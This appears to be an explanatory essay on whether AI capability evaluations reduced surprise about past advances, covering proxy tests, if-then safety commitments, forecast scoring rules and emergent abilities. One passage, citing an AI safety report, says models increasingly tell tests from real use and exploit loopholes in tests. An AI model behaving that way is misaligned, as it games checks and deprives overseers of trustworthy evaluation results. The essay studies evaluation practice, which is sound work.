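# Did capability evaluations reduce surprise about past AI advances?

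## What capability evaluations were supposed to warn of

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, for example whether it can break into a practice computer network or answer questions that a trained biologist finds hard. AI companies run these tests on their own models, as do government institutes and independent researchers. Buyers use the results to compare products, and engineers use them to see whether a change to a model helped. Since 2023, developers have also said, as a reason for testing, that evaluations warn people of a dangerous or important ability before it arrives. AI has since advanced far enough, and in sudden enough steps, that we can check this claim against events.

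*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides tests for serious danger into dangerous capability evaluations, which measure whether a model is able to cause harm, and alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to. A model can be very good at deceiving people and still rarely do it. The claim that evaluations give early warning is mostly about ability.

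### From tasks to a score

Evaluators often cannot directly test the ability that worries them. One worry is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the ideal experiment for this case, which nobody can run. Experimenters would give determined people without relevant training some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to produce and release a chemical or biological weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. Evaluators instead use proxies, either laboratory exercises with a pathogen that is harmless to people but about as hard to handle or, far more often, written questions on chemistry and biology. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the general method, in which evaluators pick a threshold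 of ability beyond which severe harm becomes possible, then use performance on the proxy tasks as evidence of where the model stands relative to it.

The cheap proxy tests are deliberately easier than the tasks they stand in for, so a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. A model that fails a biology exam probably cannot coach a novice through building a weapon, but one that passes may or may not be able to.

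Evaluation results also depend on elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, computing budget and tuning to bring out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model that had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out intermediate steps made it markedly better at some problems. A model can also look more able than it is when the test questions were in its training data and it repeats memorized answers.

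The last step turns answers into a number, usually the share of tasks the model got right. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that this number is only evidence of a capability, and that reading it as the capability itself presupposes a theory. The usual unspoken theory is classical test theory, which comes from human testing. It models an observed score $\phi$ as

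$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon$$

where $\theta$ is the true score and $\epsilon$ is random error that averages zero and has no connection with ability. If that holds, enough testing averages the error away. Language models break the assumption, because a reworded question or a changed setting shifts their answers systematically. For a single question $i$, Jo and Wilson suggest something closer to

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

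Here $s$ is the effect of the wording $x_i$, $r$ the effect of settings $h$ such as the amount of randomness in the output, and $g$ the effect of context $c$ such as standing instructions to the model. Within one test run, $h$ and $c$ normally stay the same, so adding more questions does not remove $r$ and $g$. Part of an apparent leap between two models can therefore come from a change in how they were tested. Standard practices might help, but they are new. NIST, the US standards agency, released draft guidance only in January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

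### Benchmarks, tests before release, forecasts and surveys

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Because the tasks stay fixed, scores from different years are comparable, but the benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that top models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's first report on its Gemini models, the largest of them scored 90.0% on MMLU, an exam benchmark from 2020, which put it above human experts. That left little room for later models' scores to rise, however large the advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

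A pre-deployment evaluation is a capability evaluation run on a model before the public can use it. It may include benchmarks, trials with human participants, or experts looking for weaknesses, and its results inform the decision about whether to release the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also warns that such testing has become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test.

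A forecast is a statement about what later models will do, ideally with a date and a probability, and its author may never have tested a model. The same is true of respondents to an expert survey, which collects the judgement of many researchers. Sarma and colleagues treat surveys as a forecasting method, alongside prediction markets, projections from computing power and the extension of past trends. They report that framing the same milestone differently can move survey answers by 10 to 15 years.

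### The promise of early warning

The promise of early warning dates to May 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups proposed testing for dangerous capabilities before and during large training runs. AI systems had kept showing abilities their developers had neither intended nor foreseen. Before a large run, the developer would test weaker models, some from earlier runs and some small experimental ones built on the way to the new model. It would look at how the results changed with scale and try to forecast what the planned model would do. It would then repeat the tests at intervals during the run. If the results were bad enough, it would delay or pause the run, and could then look for the cause, change the data or the method, or train a smaller model. Shevlane (2023), in a 25 May post titled *An early warning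 system for novel AI risks*, wrote that model evaluation helps identify these risks "ahead of time".

The paper concedes that some capabilities emerge only at greater scale, which makes analysis from smaller models much harder. If a small model and a somewhat larger one both score zero, there is no trend to extrapolate.

Google applied the same label to actual results. A revised version of *Gemini*, first released in December 2023, describes its dangerous-capability tests as "an early warning system, highlighting upcoming areas for safety investment". To test cyber attack skill, testers gave the models a command line and capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking through a system's defences to find hidden information. The strongest models solved various entry-level challenges, but all of them struggled with tasks that needed longer exploration and planning. Agents built on the models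 were not close to succeeding at most tasks that involved acquiring resources or improving themselves. To test knowledge of weapons, domain experts judged the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and testers asked the models over 360 closed questions on chemical hazards. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to give out information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

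Each of these findings is a nowcast, a statement of what existing models can do. The table shows that the Gemini models of the time were weak at long cyber operations, but not when a later model would be strong at them. Google DeepMind (2024) was more careful, describing mechanisms that could form a "future" early warning system. That system would measure how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and would add predictions from expert forecasters.

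A nowcast is also one-sided. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations establish lower bounds on ability and never upper ones. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still have succeeded with better elicitation. On this view, a test can mark the latest point at which somebody must act, which is useful but falls some way short of advance notice.

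Turning a nowcast into a forecast requires an assumption about the pace of progress, which developers often build into a safety buffer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how a developer picks a margin, either a number of months or an amount of "effective compute" (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods), and then chooses a test result meant to show that the model is at least that far below the dangerous threshold. A margin of six months at the usual rate of progress lasts only two months if progress triples in speed. The assumption is therefore least reliable for sudden advances, which are the ones people most want to be warned about.

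### If this score, then that safeguard

Companies have nevertheless built policies on this promise. Under an if-then commitment, as the Carnegie Endowment defines it, a model with a certain ability must have certain safeguards, and the developer delays release or further development until they are in place. In the worked example, the "tripwire" is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that people determined to misuse it reliably fail to exploit, and must store its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. The attraction is as much political as technical, because people who expect the ability next year and people who never expect it can agree to the same rule, which requires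 little beyond testing until the ability is near.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) shows the scheme working roughly as intended. The new model reached none of the danger thresholds in Google's policy, but its cyber skills were significantly better than those of earlier Gemini models, so Google planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards for the first cyber threshold. The evaluations gave warning that Gemini models were moving toward that threshold, but no estimate of when they would reach it.

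Evaluations worked less well for biology. Anthropic (2026), reviewing two and a half years of its policy, reports that its models came to pass most of the tests it could run quickly. It could then no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy for a pass to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, in May 2025. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it concedes that its uncertainty weakened the case for action.

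### Who gets the warning

Only the people who see a test result can learn from it, and they are often few. Developers see the most. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know how their models did on internal evaluations and what safety problems came up in development, but don't disclose much of this. They also note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use.

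Outside evaluators can test only what a developer gives them access to. External groups had some weeks with a December 2023 version of the largest Gemini model. They could query it but had no access to its weights or to the model before safety training, and Google wanted most of the testing done with safety filters on. These conditions work for checking the product but make it hard to find the limit of what the model can do.

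Governments depend largely on what developers and evaluators tell them, and developers have reasons to withhold information. Shevlane and colleagues wanted companies to report worrying results to regulators and to one another, but they also saw that a report could alert competitors to a coming product and prompt them to rush. Under one arrangement they sketch, developers would tell one another only that a model had passed certain high thresholds, and would keep further detail until deployment. The public usually finds out last, at or after release. The same advance can therefore be expected inside one company and surprise everyone else, so whether an evaluation reduced surprise depends on whose surprise is being measured.

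### Four jumps

A capability jump is an advance clearly larger than expected from the earlier trend on the same measure. Four advances since 2022 may qualify, and we can use them to test the claim that capability evaluations give early warning of such jumps.

- In 2022 researchers reported that language models gained some abilities abruptly as they grew. On certain tasks small models did no better than chance and much larger ones did far better, with little in between to serve as a sign.

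- In late 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Bengio and colleagues credit the underlying technique, which lets a model spend more computing power on intermediate steps, with particularly large gains on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science.

- In April 2026 cyber attack skill rose sharply, meaning the ability to find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. Little more than two years earlier, the strongest Gemini models had managed only entry-level exercises.

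- During 2026 AI systems solved open problems that had resisted professional mathematicians for decades. As late as February of that year, the mathematical feat that Bengio and colleagues singled out was gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

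## How to score evaluations on reducing surprise

How much the four jumps surprised people depends on the probabilities they had given them beforehand. Someone who gave a jump a 1% chance had much more reason to be surprised when it happened than someone who gave it 50%. To measure how much evaluations reduced surprise, we need a numerical score for surprise and two sets of forecasts to apply it to, one from people who had the evaluation results and one from people who did not.

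### Surprisal and the Brier score

Surprisal turns a probability into an amount of surprise:

$$s = -\log_2 p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave in advance to what then happened. Surprise is measured in bits, and each halving of $p$ adds one bit. If a jump happens after a 50% forecast, the surprise is one bit, and after a 10% forecast it is about 3.3 bits. If the jump doesn't happen, $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to no jump. For the 10% forecast that is 90%, so the surprise is only about 0.15 bits.

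Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, apply surprisal to weather forecasts and call it "ignorance". Suppose someone who knows the outcome sends it to someone who has only the forecast, using the shortest code the forecast allows. Surprisal is the length of that message in bits. An outcome with a forecast probability of zero has no code, so if a forecaster calls a jump impossible and it happens, the surprisal is infinite. Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to replace zeros with small probabilities.

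The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

$$B = (q - o)^2$$

Here $q$ is the probability given to the jump, and $o$ is 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some authors add up the squares for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

Surprisal and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. A forecaster who believes the chance is $b$ but states $q$ expects a score of

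$$b(1-q)^2 + (1-b)q^2 = (q-b)^2 + b(1-b)$$

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the squared term is smallest when $q = b$.

Some reasonable-looking scores reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose we scored forecasts by plain distance, $|q - o|$, where $q$ is the reported probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believed a jump in capabilities had a 30% chance would have an expected error of 0.42 if they reported 30%, but only 0.30 if they reported zero. Forecasters would therefore score best by reporting zero for every jump they thought less likely than not. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, identify the same flaw in scores that are linear in the probability given to the outcome.

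The two proper scores can still rank forecasters differently. Roulston and Smith compare forecasts of 5% and 47.5% for an event with a true chance of 25%. The 5% forecast has the better expected Brier score, about 0.228 against 0.238, but the worse expected surprisal, 1.14 bits against 0.97. Surprisal more heavily penalizes forecasters who all but rule out something that then happens, which suits a study of early warning. But one such forecast can dominate an average, so it is worth reporting both scores.

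Many forecasts about AI are about numbers, such as the top score on a benchmark at the end of next year. For these there is the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(y) - \mathbb{1}\{y \ge x\}\big)^2 \, dy$$

$F(y)$ is the forecast probability that the result will be $y$ or lower, $x$ is the actual result, and $\mathbb{1}\{y \ge x\}$ equals 1 when $y$ is at least $x$ and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the Brier score of the forecast that the result will be at or below $y$, and adds up these scores over every possible threshold $y$. Lower is better, and the score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. If a forecaster thinks benchmark scores of 40 and 60 points are equally likely and the result is 60, the CRPS is 5 points. A forecaster who named 50 points with certainty would score 10, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast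 is the size of its error. The CRPS gives partial credit for a near miss, which surprisal would not do if the forecaster had put all the probability in the wrong bracket.

### What the test results added

A raw score says little by itself, because some sets of questions are easier than others. A skill score compares it with the score $S_{\text{ref}}$ of a simple reference forecast on the same questions:

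$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}$$

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who only matches the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting one's true forecast becomes negligible as the number of independent questions grows. Meteorologists usually use the historical frequency of the weather in question as the reference. For AI, natural references are "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in its 2022 tournament beat neither.

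To measure the contribution of evaluations, the reference should be the forecast that the same people would have made without the test results. The gain, averaged over $N$ questions, is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{p_i^{\text{with}}}{p_i^{\text{without}}}$$

Both probabilities are the ones given to what actually happened on question $i$, and the average includes the questions on which nothing happened.

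In an invented case, three of ten possible jumps occur. Without test results, a forecaster gives each of the ten a 10% chance. With them, the forecaster gives a 40% chance to each of four jumps, including the three that occur, and 5% to each of the other six.

| Possible jumps | Number | Without results | With results | Gain for each (bits) | Brier score for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurred | 3 | 10% | 40% | +2.00 | 0.81 → 0.36 |
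| Did not occur, rated likelier | 1 | 10% | 40% | −0.58 | 0.01 → 0.16 |
| Did not occur, rated less likely | 6 | 10% | 5% | +0.08 | 0.01 → 0.0025 |

The total gain is about 5.9 bits, or 0.59 bits a question. The average Brier score falls from 0.25 to about 0.126, for a skill score of almost exactly 0.5. The total gain also corresponds to a gambling return, through Roulston and Smith's link between surprisal and gambling. If the forecaster without results set the odds, and the forecaster with results divided the whole stake among each question's outcomes in proportion to their own forecast probabilities, the stake would have grown about 59-fold over the ten questions.

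Some of that gain required no knowledge of which jumps were coming. A forecaster with no test results who gave all ten a 30% chance would have gained 0.22 bits a question over the 10% forecaster. The other 0.37 bits came from distinguishing the jumps that happened from those that did not. When AI is advancing quickly, anyone who gives every jump a higher chance will look well informed, so the score depends heavily on the choice of reference forecast.

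A gain of 0.59 bits is also very large by the standards of real news. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to name events that would change people's minds about 293 questions on a prediction market, where traders' prices serve as probabilities. It measured the information in each event by comparing the average price in the 24 hours before it with the average in the 24 hours after. The best model's events averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random. Even the largest price move in each 30-day window, picked in hindsight, averaged only 0.129 bits. An evaluation that consistently reduced people's surprise by half a bit per question would therefore be exceptional.

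### Finding the forecast made without the results

We seldom observe $p^{\text{without}}$. People who have read a test result cannot reliably reconstruct what they would have believed without it, and a forecast that nobody wrote down at the time cannot be recovered. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, makes this point about the human forecasts missing from many forecasting benchmarks. For the jumps since 2022, we often have only reference forecasts that can be computed afterwards, such as an extended trend line.

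A trend line through benchmark scores is itself made of evaluation results, so using it as the baseline credits a new pre-release test only with what it adds to the public history of scores. Using a forecaster with no benchmark history as the baseline credits the whole practice of testing, which will probably look much better. Either comparison can be useful, depending on whether the question is the value of one new test or of testing as a whole.

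One way to observe both forecasts is to ask the same people before and after a result comes out. Parry, Williams and colleagues did this in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, using a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with the internet alone and some with language models as well. Beforehand, 77 forecasters, including 30 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts), predicted the results. Their median prediction was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete the three core tasks. In fact, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

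Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Their median probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Nobody can yet say whether the change improved their forecasts. If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, someone who moved from 0.3% to 0.2% will gain about 0.0014 bits. If the outbreak happens, that person will lose 0.58 bits. A single question about a rare event therefore provides almost no evidence of whether a test helped. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions and three months of other news by the second survey, so the change can't be attributed to the trial alone.

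Market prices shorten the gap to hours, but how far a price moves depends on what traders already know. Dai and colleagues describe a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. The price moved by 0.135 bits when police arrested two suspects, but by only 0.002 bits when formal charges followed four days later, because traders had already absorbed the news. Similarly, an evaluation that a company publishes after everyone has tried the model may hardly move a forecast, even if the company learned a lot from it months earlier.

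Forecasters can also state in advance how an event would change their beliefs. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked eight highly skilled forecasters for the probability of a possible event, and for what they would believe about human extinction from AI if the event did or did not happen. These answers give the value of information, which is the gain in bits that a forecaster expects from learning whether the event happens. An event that would greatly change a forecast but almost certainly won't happen has a low value. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* applies conditional questions to evaluations. Its median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Answers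 like these record what a test result would mean to people before they can rationalize it. People may not change their minds as they predicted, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this once their questions begin to resolve in 2030.

The cleanest design would randomly assign forecasters to see the test results or not, ask both groups the same dated questions, and score their answers once the outcomes are known. Dai and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which three language models forecast each market question from the news available at the time, then forecast it again with the outcome of one later event added. When the best model chose the events, the average Brier score fell from 0.198 to 0.176, a skill score of 0.11. Language models suit this design because the same model can forecast in both conditions with no memory of the other. However, their training data must end before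 the events, or it may already contain the answers.

### Hits, false alarms and lead time

Most people who receive warnings see only whether an alarm was raised, not the probability behind it. Meteorologists have scored alarms for decades, and their measures are easy to apply to AI.

The hit rate is the share of events that forecasters warned about. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings after which nothing happened, and the false-alarm *rate* is the share of non-events that drew a warning. Suppose the forecaster in the invented example warns of any jump given a probability of 30% or more. Three of the four warnings are right and no jump is missed, so the hit rate is 100%, the false-alarm ratio is 25% and the false-alarm rate is one in seven. At a threshold of 5%, the forecaster would warn of all ten possible jumps, and the false-alarm ratio would be 70%. At 50%, there would be no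 warnings and no hits. The scores change with the threshold even though the forecasts stay the same, so anyone who quotes a hit rate should also quote the false alarms.

Real warning services trade off false alarms against missed events. The Department of Commerce's Office of Inspector General, which audits the US National Weather Service, found that the service had met its false-alarm goal for tornadoes in nine of the previous 12 years but had consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time.

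NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes* defines lead time as the time between the issue of a warning and the tornado. Even for tornadoes, there is more than one way to define a timely warning. In Canada, Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* counts a warning as a hit even if it comes up to 10 minutes after the tornado has started. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* avoids mixing early and late warnings by tracking the fraction of tornadoes warned in advance and the average lead time for those tornadoes alone.

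An AI ability has at least three possible arrival dates. Suppose a developer first has an internal model with the ability in January, announces it in April and releases it to everyone in July. A warning that appears in March has a lead time of minus two months, plus one month or plus four months, depending on which date counts as the arrival.

Predictions should be judged against the date when the first internal model had the ability. A statement made after that date is only a nowcast, even if the ability is new to the public. Some of the danger also starts then, since employees can use the model and thieves can steal it. Outsiders often learn this date late or never. The announcement date is then the best substitute, although it overstates the warning time by however long the developer kept quiet. General release is the relevant date for people who must prepare for widespread use, such as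 the maintainers of software that attackers will probe. The public's warning time starts when a test result is published, even if the laboratory ran the test earlier.

Lead time can be negative by more than a year. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test of practical laboratory troubleshooting. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test. But the first model to beat the median virologist, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had come out in February 2024. Although the test measured the ability well, it detected it only after the public could already use it.

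### Months ahead of trend, and the missing unit

To decide whether an advance was a jump at all, we can express its size in time:

$$\text{months ahead} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score on the fitted line}}{\text{slope of the line per month}}$$

If scores have risen by 2 points a month and a new model lands 9 points above the trend line, it is 4.5 months ahead of trend. This measures the error in a forecast that extended the trend, not a lead time. The number should be reported with the usual scatter of models around the line, because 4.5 months means little if ordinary models often land three months above or below it. It is also unstable when progress has been slow. If scores had risen by only half a point a month, the same 9 points would put the model 18 months ahead.

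Even when the jump is stated in months, its size depends on how capability is measured, and there is no agreed unit. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose five successive models, six months apart, have time horizons of one, two, four, eight and 16 hours. On a scale that counts doublings, the fifth model is exactly on trend. But a straight line fitted to the first four horizons in hours predicts 9.5 hours for the fifth model, which puts it about 17 months ahead.

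Percentage scores can make steady progress look as if it is slowing. Scores of 50%, 73% and 88% show gains of 23 points and then 15, but each step multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.7. Scores that give credit only for a fully correct answer can also make smooth progress look abrupt.

Combining many benchmarks does not settle which scale is right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, models the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

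$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The calculation finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once. How far apart two models end up depends on the curve, however, and other S-shaped curves can fit about as well and give different gaps. The order of the models mostly survives such a change, but the gaps between them may not. The mix of benchmarks matters too. Designers build new tests around what current models can nearly do, and if those tests favour the newest models' strengths, the index can bend upward partly for that reason. Narrower indices, such as one for cyber attack skill, inherit these doubts.

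Anyone claiming that a jump occurred should name the measure and the scale, preferably before the result arrives. The claim is much stronger if the jump appears on more than one reasonable scale. Forecasts of concrete events, such as whether a model will find a working attack on a named program by a given date, mostly avoid this problem because their outcomes don't depend on the choice of scale.

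### Selection, hindsight and double counting

The four advances since 2022 are a biased sample, since people remember them because they happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how such a sample can distort a comparison of forecasters. In its simulation, an ideal forecaster uses all the available information, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of the ideal forecaster's predictions. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error is 6.96, against 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. Among only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error is lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

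The same thing happens in the invented example if we add a pundit who gives each of the ten jumps a 90% chance. On the three that occur, the pundit's surprisal is 0.15 bits each, compared with 1.32 for the forecaster with test results. But over all ten, the pundit's surprisal averages 1.27 bits per question more than that of the forecaster who knew nothing and said 10%.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted and then checking the outcomes, rather than grouping them by outcome. Here that means checking how many of the four jumps rated at 40% occurred (three) and how many of the six rated at 5% did (none). For AI, it means collecting the warnings that proved wrong as well as those that proved right. The laboratory trial belongs in that collection because forecasters expected language models to help novices a great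 deal, and the trial found no measurable help.

In hindsight, a vague remark can look like a prediction. A developer's statement that cyber skills are improving quickly, like the one Google made about Gemini 2.5, fits almost any later outcome and contains no probability to score. Its effect on surprise can be scored only if somebody wrote down forecasts before and after reading it. Studies that recreate past forecasts have to keep information about the outcome from reaching the forecasters. For *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), researchers recruited people after many of the scientific events in question had occurred, gave them the same evidence as an AI model, and told them to skip any event they recognized. That removes the most obvious leaks, but a person can forget a particular paper and still know which way the field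 went. Dai and colleagues gave their models only news articles dated before each forecast and kept them off ordinary web search because web pages can change after their stated date.

Counting is a further problem, because benchmark scores rise together. When a stronger model comes out, it tends to do better at mathematics, programming and science at once. Dai and colleagues found that even the skill of proposing informative questions, which no standard benchmark tests, had a correlation of 0.90 with the ECI across their eight models. If $n$ outcomes have an average correlation $\rho$ with one another, a standard approximation for the number of independent cases they are worth is

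$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.2. If all three jumps in the invented example came from a single new model, the 5.9 bits rest largely on the forecaster being right about one thing. To avoid this problem, Dai and colleagues kept only one version of markets that differed only in a deadline or a threshold. Someone scoring AI forecasts could likewise group all the questions that one model release decides. Four jumps in four years would still leave few independent cases, so a computed gain should carry a wide margin of error.

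### Less surprise and better decisions

A forecast can be accurate but useless. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. It also says that deliberately forecasting a rare event too often, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss would have serious consequences.

Meteorologists capture this with a simple model. Protection costs $C$, and the event costs $L$ if it strikes without protection, so protection is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds $C/L$. Suppose that safeguards against each of the ten invented jumps cost 1 unit and prevent all the harm, and that an unprotected jump costs 5. The threshold is then 20%. The forecaster without test results never protects and loses 15 units to the three jumps that occur. The one with results protects four times, spends 4 units and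 loses nothing more. If safeguards instead cost 2.5 units, the threshold rises to 50%. Neither forecaster protects, so the test results save nothing, even though the gain is still 0.59 bits a question.

Roulston and Smith connect these decisions to the scores. If people's ratios of $C$ to $L$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average result of their decisions is equivalent to the Brier score. Surprisal corresponds to a spread that gives more weight to ratios near 0 and near 1. The ratio is near 0 for inexpensive precautions against enormous harm. This is a further reason to prefer surprisal for dangerous abilities, where a rise in probability from 0.1% to 1% may justify action but barely changes a Brier score.

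The usefulness of an accurate forecast also depends on how early it comes. If securing a model's weights takes a year, a warning three months ahead reduces surprise but still leaves the weights unsecured for nine months after the ability arrives. Acting on a warning can also make it look wrong. If a developer responds to a bad test result by pausing training, as Shevlane and colleagues proposed, the ability may not arrive within the stated period, and the warning is scored as a false alarm. Forecasting whether an ability will appear, rather than whether it will cause harm, reduces this problem because safeguards can prevent the harm without preventing the ability. It does not help when the developer stops building the model. In that case, the only fair question is what the model would have been able to do had training continued.

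## Experiments on predicting sudden abilities

The abilities that appeared abruptly as language models grew are the easiest of the four jumps to study by experiment. Researchers can train a series of increasingly large models, forecast what the next one will do, then train it and check the forecast. But they first had to work out how much of the abruptness was real.

### Near chance, then well above it

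*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper mostly measured scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. Anyone who assumed that LaMDA would learn arithmetic at the same point as GPT-3 would have underestimated the compute needed by a factor of about five.

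Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, did no better than chance even at their largest sizes, which took around 5 × 10²³ operations to train. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size with a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. The test had measured GPT-3 correctly, but GPT-3's developers made the wrong forecast from the result.

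Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. They also pointed to dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors, on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still did no better than random guessing. They called such tasks prime candidates for future emergence but did not say when the abilities might emerge.

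### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$ and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting a whole answer of $L$ tokens right is then

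$$\text{exact match} = p^L$$

For a ten-token answer, per-token accuracies of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give exact-match scores of about 0.11, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by half a token at each step, from 2 to 0.5. Exact-match scores rise much more sharply for longer answers. If the answer has 100 tokens, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.95 gets 0.6% of answers right, and one with 0.99 gets 37%.

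Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gets about one in a thousand ten-token answers right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but generated more test questions, every model scored above chance.

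Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at the abilities in BIG-Bench that Wei had labelled emergent. Over 92% appeared under one of two scores: exact match, or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model rates the right option most probable and no credit otherwise. That share would mean less if most of the tasks used those two scores anyway. They avoided this problem by rescoring LaMDA models with the Brier score on multiple-choice tasks where the models had shown jumps, and the jumps disappeared. They also made image models that improved smoothly appear to gain an ability suddenly, by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error fell below a cutoff.

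### What the reply leaves standing

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper makes the weaker claim that some earlier reports of emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, and it expressly does not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. In 2024 Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

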